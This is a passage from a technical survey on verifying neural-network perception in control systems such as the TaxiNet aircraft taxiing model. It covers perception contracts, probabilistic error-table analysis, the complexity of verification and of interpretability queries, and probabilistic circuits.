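The taxiing aircraft is part of a feedback loop, because each steering command changes the position from which the camera takes the next picture. The specification limits only the aircraft's position, so a proof can leave out the pictures. It treats the camera and the network as a single component that receives the true position and returns an estimate, and it assumes a limit on the estimate's error.

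A version with one dimension is enough to show how this works. Let x be the aircraft's offset from the centre line in metres, with positive values to the right. The network outputs x + e, where e is its error and the size of e is at most ε. At each step, the controller moves the aircraft back by half of the estimated offset:

x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e

In the worst case both terms push in the same direction, so

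|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5ε

Suppose the specification requires the aircraft to stay within 5 metres of the line. If the aircraft is within 5 metres now and ε is at most 5, its next offset is at most 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. The same argument applies at every later step, so an aircraft that starts within the limit never leaves it. A condition that each step preserves is called an invariant, and most proofs about such systems depend on finding one. The bound on ε can't be any looser. For example, at x = 5 with e = −6, the network outputs −1, and the controller steers the aircraft outwards to 5.5 metres.

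Applying the inequality n times gives

|xₙ| ≤ 0.5ⁿ|x₀| + (1 − 0.5ⁿ)ε

The first term shrinks towards zero, so the offset settles to at most ε. If the aircraft starts with an offset of 4 metres and ε is 1 metre, the offset is at most 2.5 metres after one step, 1.75 after two and 1.375 after three.

The requirement on the network, ε ≤ 5, follows from the specification, the controller and the aircraft's motion, but it is surprisingly weak. A network that outputs zero for every picture meets it, because its error never exceeds 5 metres while the aircraft is within 5 metres of the line. The aircraft then never steers and stays at its starting offset, which is safe in this model. A more realistic model might include wind that pushes the aircraft up to w metres sideways at each step. The requirement then becomes ε ≤ 5 − 2w. If the wind can push the aircraft up to 1 metre, the permitted error falls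 to 3 metres, and the network that always outputs zero no longer meets the requirement. A requirement derived in this way is reliable only if the model of the aircraft's motion is accurate.

A single number for ε is also stricter than necessary. The next offset is within the limit whenever |x − e| ≤ 10. At x = 5, this allows any error from −5 to 15, and so any estimate from 0 to 20. At the right-hand edge, the network only has to avoid placing the aircraft on the left, and overestimating its distance from the line does little harm. The most permissive requirement is therefore a set of acceptable estimates for each true position.

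### Perception contracts

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, construct such sets for a network that finds lane markings. Let M(x, c) be the set of acceptable estimates when the vehicle is in state x under conditions c, such as the lighting and the road surface. A proof needs M to meet two conditions:

1. For every x and c, the set M(x, c) contains the estimate that the real camera and network produce.
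2. If x satisfies the invariant and the controller acts on any estimate in M(x, c), the next state also satisfies the invariant.

The second condition involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion, which engineers can write as equations or code, so the difficulty of the pictures affects only the first condition. In the runway example, the set of estimates from 2x − 10 to 2x + 10 meets the second condition.

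To build the set, the method first divides the possible states into regions and uses linear regression in each to find where the network's estimates tend to fall. An optimiser then finds the largest distance from this centre that still excludes every unsafe estimate. Suppose the runway network's estimates are typically 1 metre too low, so the centre is x − 1. Over the whole range from −5 to 5, the nearest unsafe estimate is 4 metres from the centre, so the estimates may scatter by up to 4 metres. If the method treats the left half of the runway separately, the permitted scatter there rises to 6 metres. With smaller regions, the set can therefore include more of the network's outputs.

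Hsieh and colleagues applied the method to a simulated electric car and a simulated robot that follows rows of corn. They then used a program checker called CBMC to verify the controller's code together with M. Checking the code matters because it can differ from the mathematics. For example, the controller's formula divides by the speed, and programmers usually replace that division with a function that handles a speed of zero.

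Hsieh and colleagues did not try to prove the first condition, which they regard as hard if not impossible to establish formally. Instead, they measured how often the network's estimates fell inside M on test pictures. The share was above 90% in some conditions, with smaller regions and a narrower range of environments, but much lower in others. They warn against treating this share as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled the test conditions uniformly and conditions on real roads are not uniformly distributed.

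*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory and presents algorithms that learn the contracts from a finite set of images. For a lane-keeping car and a crop-following robot, the contracts held up well on new images from running systems. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm narrows the set of states and conditions until the contract supports the proof, and can find conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. An engineer can turn such a condition into an operating rule, which would be much harder with a region of pixel values.

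During operation, a controller has to work out where the aircraft might be from the network's output, whereas the verifier starts from a true position and works out what the network might output. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore trains a function that maps each estimate to a possible error, which the controller can allow for. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also uses the contract to infer possible true states from an estimate, and combines this with a risk heuristic. If the runway network's error is at most 1 metre and its estimate is 2 metres, the aircraft is between 1 and 3 metres from the line, and a cautious controller can prepare for 3.

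### Deriving the requirement automatically

A page of algebra gives the set of safe estimates in the runway example. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to derive such a set for a simplified model of Boeing's TaxiNet system. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of straight ahead. The model divides both the offset and the heading into left, centre and right, so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller can turn left, turn right or go straight.

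The program first assumes perfect estimates, to confirm that the controller and the aircraft's motion are safe by themselves. Then it lets the network output anything and finds every sequence of estimates that leads to a violation. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption under which the system is safe, so the system is safe with a given network if and only if the network satisfies that assumption.

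When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, only three of the nine estimates are safe: "right, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right". All three make the controller turn left, the only command that prevents a violation. An estimate can therefore be wrong about the position or the heading and still be safe. If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight, six of the nine are safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training and testing networks against these looser targets instead of requiring the exact answer, and Boeing was using them to help work out what to require of the network.

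The derived assumptions were much smaller than the models they came from. With nine possible outputs, the controller and aircraft together had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 303 possible outputs, they had 92,709 and 301 states, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

The paper doesn't prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, and describes such a proof as infeasible. Instead, a monitor can compare the network's outputs with the assumption while the aircraft is moving and stop the system before a violation. The aircraft needs the network because its true position isn't available, so the monitor has to rely on the network's estimates alone. It therefore rejects some sequences of estimates that would have been harmless. With the monitor in place, the model of the system never violated either of the two safety limits. However, the probability that the monitor had stopped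 the aircraft approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. An aircraft that keeps stopping meets the safety specification but may never reach the runway.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

A less demanding approach accepts that the network will sometimes be wrong and calculates how often this leads to a violation. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for a version of TaxiNet with 24 layers and colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities taken from the network's confusion matrix, which counts how often each true situation received each estimate. For the heading, 11,108 test pictures gave these counts:

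| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network is right with probability 4,748 / 7,035 (about 0.675) and outputs "left" with probability 0.304. A second table covers the offset, which the study divides into five bands. The two tables, the controller and the aircraft's motion form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. PRISM, a standard tool, then calculates the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. One such calculation, for 30 steps, took less than 0.1 seconds. The network's size does not affect the amount of computation, because a table's size depends only on the number of possible outputs.

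Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that examines values inside the network. Rules extracted from the network identify internal patterns that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If a picture triggers a rule, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after too many rejections. About 82% of the pictures passed. Accuracy on these was 66% for the offset and 76% for the heading, compared with 62% and 70% without the guard. The calculated probability of a violation also fell.

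Apart from the guard, this analysis requires no access to the network's parameters, and engineers already produce confusion matrices routinely. But like any guarantee based on test pictures, the result holds only if the pictures are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and if those conditions stay fixed. In the model, each picture fails the guard with probability 0.179, whatever happened to the last one, so the probability of three failures in a row is about 0.6%. If low sun causes the first failure, it will probably cause the next two, so the real probability could be many times higher.

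The zeros in the table also need careful interpretation. In the 398 pictures taken furthest to the left, the network never placed the aircraft on the right. Even if those pictures were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75% at the usual 95% confidence level. The paper calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but it left out transitions that never occurred in the tests, and the calculation could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

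Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested how much the assumption of fixed conditions matters. They divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones and made a separate table for each group. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright pictures and 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line within 40 steps. The figures below are worst cases, assuming at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight.

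| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| All pictures pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is calculated as if the light changed at random from one step to the next. It is ten times the figure for a bright day and little more than half the figure for darkness. An airport that allowed the system to run only in good light would need the bright-day figure in the first row, which the pooled analysis cannot provide.

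Watson and colleagues also give a rule for combining stretches of a journey when nobody knows the order of lighting conditions in advance. If every stretch has a failure probability of at most ε, and leaves the aircraft in a condition from which this is true of the next stretch as well, then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 0.05, the bound for ten stretches is about 0.40. Each stretch guarantees what the next one assumes. The rule is useful mainly when ε is very small, and TaxiNet's error rates are far too high for a long taxi in variable light.

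To separate conditions, someone still has to list them. Separate tables for bright and dark pictures don't cover a wet runway that reflects the sky. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a method that builds an abstraction from sample runs, derives a guarantee, and then uses data from where the system will operate to check whether the guarantee still applies there.

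### Putting a model of the camera inside the proof

All of these methods avoid analysing the network. A proof that includes it needs a description of the pictures the network might receive from each position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* gets this description from a second network, a generator trained to produce realistic runway pictures. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's offset in metres, its heading in degrees and two numbers meant to capture other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. The researchers fed the generator's output into the steering network, so the combined network takes these four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

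The proof then divides the range of offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds the smallest and largest steering commands that the combined network can produce. The equations of motion convert these limits into a set of cells that the aircraft might enter next. This set includes every cell the aircraft can enter, and possibly some it can't, so if no chain of cells leads off the runway, the aircraft can't leave it.

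The runway extends 10 metres on each side of the centre line. The analysis guaranteed that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any starting offset within it, as long as its heading error was reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards. If the aircraft started anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it would reach a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there.

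The researchers had to make considerable simplifications to get these results. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), which builds on this work, they reduced the original colour pictures from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 pixels in greyscale, and replaced their first generator with a simpler network trained to imitate it. They also restricted the two extra inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8, because pictures from the edges of the original range contained visible faults.

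The guarantee covers only pictures the generator can produce. To estimate what this leaves out, the researchers measured the distance from each of their 10,000 training pictures to the closest picture the generator could make. Most were close, but none was an exact match, and a small difference in pixels can change a network's output. All the training pictures also came from the same 200 metres of one runway, so the measurement doesn't show how well the generator would work in other weather or at other times of day.

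Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*. They argue that a proof of this kind guarantees nothing about the physical world, because the generator's latent states have no physical meaning, and that the method does not scale to large images. The scaling problem is hard to dispute, but the claim about physical guarantees is too strong for the runway system. Its generator takes the offset and heading as separate inputs, so the proof does reach a conclusion in metres. The objection does apply to the generator's other two inputs. An inspector can't tell from their range, −0.8 to 0.8, whether the proof covers dusk or a runway with skid marks.

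If a world model's entire state is a latent vector, a verifier might prove that the model never enters some region of its latent space. But that proves nothing about the aircraft's position on the runway unless someone can relate the region to the aircraft's offset. A translation from latent vectors to metres would also need a bound on its error. Any safety argument that depends on a learned world model faces this problem, including those the Guaranteed Safe AI programme envisages for advanced systems.

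Engineers can avoid latent inputs by describing the variation themselves. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) maps uncertainty in the vehicle's state to geometric changes in the image, and derives bounds that ordinary verification tools can use. Each input to this mapping has a known meaning, but the mapping covers only effects that someone has expressed as geometry. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues more broadly that a world model can predict well without representing what a safety argument needs. For instance, a model may learn that poor visibility is associated with collisions without specifying the visibility below which the vehicle must not drive.

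### Why large networks are hard to verify

Even with a good description of the inputs, the network itself is hard to verify. Most of the networks that verifiers can handle use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of positive and zero outputs, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a verifier can check quickly. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ such patterns. That is about 4.3 billion for the small steering network with 32 units, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300.

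Many patterns never occur, and good verifiers rule out large groups of them at once. In *Reluplex* (2017), however, Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that no shortcut is likely to work every time. The question of whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in the worst case. Their proof shows that ReLU networks can encode logical puzzles. Take the statement "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula

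1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A network that adds up 1,000 such formulas reaches a total of 1,000 only if one assignment makes all the statements true. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve any puzzle of this form, including the Pythagorean triples problem whose proof took up 200 terabytes.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and many useful networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified several properties of networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the angles between their paths. Since the inputs are physical quantities, engineers could write the properties directly, without a contract or an image generator.

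In 2025 and 2026, whether a verifier can complete a proof depends more on the property than on the number of parameters. Since 2022, VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The property to prove is narrow: small changes to one particular picture don't change the answer. Near a single picture, most of the ReLUs can't switch between positive and zero, so the verifier has few patterns of active and inactive ReLUs to check. A proof about every picture that an aircraft might meet has to cover a far larger set of inputs. For that task, Watson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that network verification works only for networks of modest size and that realistic sensors are hard to model, so they used error tables. The runway proof with a generator had to use pictures of 128 pixels, whereas TaxiNet's own pictures have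 72,000.

### Models built to be verified

Designers who know they will need a proof can train a network that is easier to verify. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019) does this by making more of the network's ReLUs stable. A ReLU is stable over a range of inputs if it is positive for all of them or zero for all of them. The verifier then doesn't have to consider both cases. For inputs between 1 and 2, ReLU(3x − 1) is stable because 3x − 1 runs from 2 to 5, but ReLU(3x − 4) is unstable because 3x − 4 runs from −1 to 2.

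Their training procedure calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each unit's input and adds a penalty of

−tanh(1 + lu)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For the stable unit above, lu is 10 and the penalty is almost −1. For the unstable one, lu is −2 and the penalty is about 0.76, so training tends to push the unit towards one side or the other. The researchers also trained the networks to have many zero weights. That change alone made some previously intractable proofs feasible, and the stability penalty made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. This approach is limited because a network whose units are all stable over some range computes a linear formula there, which may be too simple for the task.

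Another option is to replace the network with a different kind of model. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that has learned a control task. A tree trained only on recordings of the network's decisions can fail when its mistakes lead to situations the recordings don't cover. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and trains the tree again with those decisions. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would have worse consequences, since a small tree can't copy everything.

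The resulting trees performed as well as the original networks on three tasks. For a simple game based on Pong, the researchers proved that the tree never loses. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, they proved that the tree keeps the system stable. For a version of the Atari game Pong, they proved that small changes to the input don't change the tree's action. A verifier can treat each path through such a tree as a short list of inequalities. Because the tree replaces the network in operation, the proof applies to the model that runs, which avoids Rudin's objection to explanations that only approximate a model.

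VIPER's decision trees took the positions and speeds of objects as input, not images. A tree that branched on the brightness of individual pixels would be just as easy to analyse path by path, but nobody could state the specification in terms of pixels. In the runway example, a tree could replace the controller, but interpreting the camera images would still require a network and a contract for that network's errors.

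Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the computation that proofs require by using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's parameters what algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of K numbers and tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but with K = 4 and 64 possible numbers there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, and each further number in the list multiplies that total by 64.

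The networks solve the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whichever number receives the most. A proof that uses this fact can establish separately that larger numbers get more attention and that the copying works, which takes far fewer steps than running the network on every list. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism. Explanations that were more faithful to the network also gave tighter bounds on its accuracy.

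The shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than the networks actually had. Part of the reason is that an explanation never accounts for everything in a network, and the proof has to allow for the worst case in the rest. Suppose 100 unexplained contributions could each shift an output by 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.1. A proof that doesn't establish the signs has to allow for 1.0. Gross and colleagues identify the compounding of such errors as a key obstacle to using the method. Their networks had one layer, and in a deeper network the allowance for one layer would become an uncertainty in the input to the next. Their guarantee is also an average over all lists, so it would suit a specification that tolerates a known rate of mistakes better than one that requires the aircraft to stay on the runway every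 time.

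## Which questions a reasoner can put to a model, and at what cost

A safety proof settles whether any permitted input to a model can lead to a violation. Other programs may need a probability, a count of cases, the smallest change in the input that would alter the output, or a short list of facts that guarantees the output whatever else is true. A single run of the model provides none of these. A program could find them all by running the model on every possible input, but with n yes-or-no inputs that takes 2ⁿ runs. Whether there is a faster way depends mainly on the form of the model.

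### Four queries about one rule

Suppose an aircraft may taxi by itself in daylight if the camera can see the centre line, and at night if the runway lights are on. With a for daylight, b for a visible centre line and c for lights on, the rule is

(a and b) or (not a and c)

The two halves can't both be true, since one requires daylight and the other darkness. The first half is true in 2 cases, because c can be either true or false. The second half is also true in 2 cases, because b can be either. The rule therefore permits taxiing in 2 + 2 = 4 of the 8 possible cases.

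Probabilities can be computed the same way. If a, b and c are independent and have probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the aircraft may taxi with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A program can multiply the probabilities within each half because the two conditions there involve different variables.

On a day when the lights are on but the line is hidden, the aircraft may not taxi. The smallest change that would permit it is a single one, either uncovering the line or nightfall. As for which facts suffice, daylight and a visible line are enough whether or not the lights are on. A visible line and lights that are on are also enough at any hour, but neither half of the rule mentions that pair, so a program that only reads off the two halves will miss it.

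The same rule can also take the form

(not a or b) and (a or c)

which means that the line must be visible if it is day, and the lights must be on if it is night. Each part is true in 6 of the 8 cases, but multiplying the two shares gives 4.5 cases out of 8, which is impossible. The parts share the variable a, so whether one is true affects whether the other is. In a longer formula of this kind, a program has to allow for the overlaps among its parts, and n parts have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. Counting is also at least as hard as finding out whether a formula can be true at all, since a count of zero would settle that.

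### A map of logical languages

*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen languages, or ways of writing down a logical function. Knowledge compilation translates a formula once, perhaps slowly, into a language that makes later queries fast. The paper records how compact each language is and which operations take polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the formula's size, such as its square.

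Each language in the map is a graph of "and" and "or" nodes with variables or their negations at the bottom. The languages differ in the restrictions they place on the graph. In this part of the map, each row adds one restriction to those above it.

| Added restriction | Language | Queries that become fast |
|---|---|---|
| The parts of each "and" share no variables | DNNF | Can the formula be true? Does a given clause follow from it? What are all the true cases? |
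| The parts of each "or" exclude one another | d-DNNF | How many cases are true? Is the formula always true? Do given facts suffice for it? |
| Each "or" tests one variable | FBDD | None |
| Every path tests variables in the same order | OBDD | Are two formulas equivalent? |
| All formulas use one agreed order | OBDD with a fixed order | Does one formula follow from another? |

The first version of the taxi rule meets the first three restrictions, so counting took a single addition. The second version breaks the first restriction because both parts of its "and" contain a.

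Each added restriction makes the language less compact, assuming some widely believed conjectures about computation. To see the effect of ordering, suppose an alarm should sound if any of 20 doors is both open and unguarded. A diagram that tests the doors one at a time, first whether a door is open and then whether it is unguarded, needs 40 test nodes. A diagram that tests which doors are open before testing any guards needs a separate branch for each of the 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible sets of open doors.

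Darwiche and Marquis advise designers to list the operations an application needs and then choose the most compact language that supports them. DNNF lets a program quickly remove any number of variables from a formula while keeping everything the formula implies about the remaining ones, but none of the three diagram languages in the table allows this. Among the languages in the map that are suitable for compilation, only OBDD with a fixed order lets a program quickly negate a formula and join two formulas with either "and" or "or". So a module that has to hide its private variables before sharing a formula needs a different language from one whose formulas other modules will combine.

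Compilation can't make every formula easy to query, because the compiled version may be exponentially larger than the original. Compiling is worthwhile when the result is small enough to store and programs will query it many times.

The map also separates languages that people can read and write fairly easily from those suited to compilation. The second version of the taxi rule is in conjunctive normal form, which people often use to write down knowledge as a list of conditions, but a program can't in general test quickly whether a clause follows from such a list. Darwiche and Marquis consider the most powerful compiled languages unsuitable for people to write or interpret directly.

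### Decision diagrams, linear classifiers and neural networks

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used the cost of queries to test the common belief that decision trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Their models have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. One class of models is strictly more interpretable than another, with respect to a query, if the query belongs to an easier complexity class for it. They studied three main queries:

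- **Minimum change:** can changing at most k inputs flip the output?
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** can a program fix the output by keeping at most k of the present input values, whatever the other inputs are?
- **Counting completions:** if some inputs are fixed, how many settings of the others give a "yes"?

| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
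| Minimum change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams are FBDDs, which include decision trees, and the networks use ReLUs. Katz and colleagues found that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder, and would probably stay hard even for a program that could solve any NP problem instantly. Researchers believe that #P-complete problems, the hardest counting problems in #P, are harder still.

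A simple credit-scoring model shows why the first two columns differ. A bank gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for an old account, and approves anyone with at least 6. Suppose an applicant has only a job and savings, for 8 points. To find the smallest set of facts that guarantees her approval, a program adds up her facts from most points to fewest. The job alone gives 5, which isn't enough, but the job and savings give 8, which is enough whether or not she owns a home or has an old account. This procedure always finds the smallest set for a linear classifier, but it doesn't help count how many of the 16 possible applicants the bank would approve. The answer is 8, and to find it a program has to consider the many ways of reaching 6 points.

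A decision tree has the opposite strengths. A program can count the "yes" cases by adding up those at the end of each "yes" branch, but a short sufficient reason can be hard to find because its conditions may not match any single branch, as with the visible line and working lights in the taxi rule.

Linear classifiers are easier than decision diagrams for finding the smallest sufficient reason, but decision diagrams are easier for counting, so which class is more interpretable depends on the query. There is more support for the usual belief that neural networks are less interpretable than either. Decision diagrams are easier than neural networks on all three queries, while linear classifiers are easier on two and as hard for counting. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison depends on the chosen queries, and they don't claim that it is the right notion of interpretability.

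The table also measures the computation each question takes relative to the size of the model. A diagram may be much larger than a network that computes the same function. There is almost certainly no fast way to convert every network into a diagram, because a program could use it to count any network's completions quickly.

The difficulty of answering a question can also depend on how many values each input feature can take. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that, for classifiers written as logical formulas, checking one kind of explanation takes time proportional to the number of features if each feature is a yes-or-no value. If features can take more values, the same check becomes coNP-complete, or about as hard as proving that a formula is never true.

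### Probabilistic circuits

Counting treats every case as equally likely, but most programs need probabilities that differ between cases. An ordinary classifier gives only the probability of a label given a set of features. Peharz (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* that such a network can't predict some of the features from the others. A bank's network may output the chance of default given income, age and debts, but a program can't use it to estimate the income of an applicant who left that field blank. That estimate requires a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of values.

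Graphical models, such as the diagram of rain and wet pavement, describe joint distributions, but exact calculations can take exponential time when the diagram is large and its variables are densely linked. Peharz calls such models easy to represent but "hard to run".

A probabilistic circuit is a joint distribution built from three kinds of unit. Input units contain simple distributions, usually over one variable. Product units multiply their inputs, and sum units take weighted averages. The rain model is a very small circuit:

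p(R, W) = 0.3 × [R = 1] × p₁(W) + 0.7 × [R = 0] × p₂(W)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The probability of a wet pavement is 0.9 under p₁ and 0.2 under p₂. To find the probability of a wet pavement whatever the weather, a program replaces both brackets with 1 and evaluates the circuit once, which gives 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. A second evaluation with R = 1 and a wet pavement gives 0.27. Dividing the second result by the first gives the same 66% chance of rain as before.

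The same two passes compute any conditional probability of this kind in a circuit with thousands of variables, whichever of them are missing. The circuit must be decomposable, meaning that the inputs of each product unit share no variables, and smooth, meaning that the inputs of each sum unit all cover the same variables. Decomposability is the first restriction in Darwiche and Marquis's table, applied to multiplication instead of "and".

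### Multiplying and comparing two models

*A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) extends the logical map to circuits. It breaks complicated queries into simple steps. For example, a program can compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution, q, is from another, p, by dividing p by q, taking the logarithm, multiplying by p and summing over all cases. The atlas lists the properties each step requires of its inputs and the properties its output will have, so engineers can work backwards from a query to the models that support it.

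| Query | Properties that make it exact and fast | Without the property in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two models | Compatible | #P-hard (compatible) |
| Squared difference between two models | Compatible | #P-hard (compatible) |
| Entropy of one model | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | coNP-hard (deterministic) |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Compatible, both deterministic | #P-hard (deterministic) |

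In a deterministic circuit, at most one input of each sum unit is non-zero for any given case. The rain circuit is deterministic because the weather can't be both rainy and dry.

Two circuits are compatible if their product units split the variables in the same way. Suppose one circuit is f₁(x₁) × f₂(x₂, x₃) and the other is g₁(x₁) × g₂(x₂, x₃). Their product splits into f₁g₁ and f₂g₂. If each variable has ten values, a program can sum the product over all 1,000 combinations by summing f₁g₁ over 10 values, summing f₂g₂ over 100 combinations and multiplying the two results. If the second circuit is g₁(x₁, x₂) × g₂(x₃) instead, the product links all three variables and the sum no longer separates in this way. With three variables, choosing a good order of summation still saves some work, but with hundreds of variables and many different splits there may be no good order.

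To combine one model with another, a program has to multiply them. For example, to find a bank's average credit score for applicants with a missing field, a program multiplies the scoring model by a model of the applicants and sums the result. In neuro-symbolic systems, computing the probability that two rules both hold requires compatible circuits for the rules, according to *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023).

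Designers have to agree on the split before training because it is part of the circuit's structure, and ordinary training changes only the weights. If two teams choose different splits, a program can't, in general, multiply their circuits in reasonable time, even if both circuits fit their data well and quickly answer every query about their own variables. Vergari and colleagues prove that this multiplication is #P-hard even when each circuit is deterministic and splits its own variables consistently throughout. The interface should therefore specify the agreed split, along with the units and meaning of each variable.

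Simple models are an exception. A sum of decision trees can take a form that is compatible with any smooth and decomposable circuit, so its designers don't need to coordinate with the other circuit's designers. Engineers can also lose a property by accident. They often average two deterministic circuits to improve accuracy, but the resulting circuit, though decomposable, is usually not deterministic, so a program may no longer be able to compute its entropy exactly.

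The atlas complements Tull and colleagues' idea of a framework. A framework specifies which calculations are meaningful, such as the effect of hosing the pavement, and the circuit's structure determines which of them are practical for a program to perform. Neither shows that the variables correspond to the right things in the world.

### Whether the worst case matters

A #P-hardness result concerns the hardest instances, and real models may be much easier. Barceló and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, and one of their results illustrates it. If a linear classifier's weights are small whole numbers, a program can count quickly by tallying how many combinations reach each total. The bank's score has only 12 possible totals. With 100 inputs worth up to 10 points each, there are about 10³⁰ combinations but at most 1,001 totals. For neural networks, counting remains #P-complete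 even under the same restriction on weights.

Upper limits on computation can also be too pessimistic. In theory, the product of two circuits can be as large as the product of their sizes. When Vergari and colleagues multiplied deterministic circuits learned from real data, the result was only slightly larger than the bigger of the two. Computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence took between 0.3 and 4 seconds on six of the seven datasets in their main comparison, and 65 seconds on the seventh.

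Some questions about a model are hard to answer even when the explanation sought is short. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) proves this for decision sets and decision lists, two common formats for if-then rules, using parameterized complexity with the size of the explanation treated as small. In both formats, finding a small change that flips the decision remains hard. Rules that people find easy to read may therefore still be hard to query by program.

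These are worst-case results, so they can't predict how long a query will take on a particular model, which is best found by running it. A bank that audits its model overnight can reasonably try a solver on an NP-complete query and see whether it finishes. A controller that has to issue a command every tenth of a second needs a limit on running time that always holds, which a polynomial bound provides if the circuit is small enough.

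### When an estimate is enough

A program can often estimate a quantity that it can't calculate exactly. For example, it can run a model of any form on 10,000 random cases and usually estimate the share of "yes" outputs to within one percentage point, which is accurate enough for an irrigation controller.

Sampling works badly for rare events. An event with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear at all in 10,000 cases, and estimating its probability to within about 10% takes around 100 million cases. Sampling also can't prove that a reason is sufficient. Even if 10,000 random cases all give the same output, there may still be an exception. That risk is acceptable in a letter to a loan applicant but not in a rule that prevents an aircraft from moving.

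The form of the model still matters for estimates with a guaranteed relative error. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can efficiently approximate the count for a linear classifier to any chosen relative accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no program can do this efficiently for all neural networks.

Exact and approximate methods can also be combined. Vergari and colleagues suggest using their atlas to find the hard steps in a query and approximating only those. Peharz lists hybrids of circuits and intractable models among the main lines of circuit research over the past decade.

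### How well tractable models fit data

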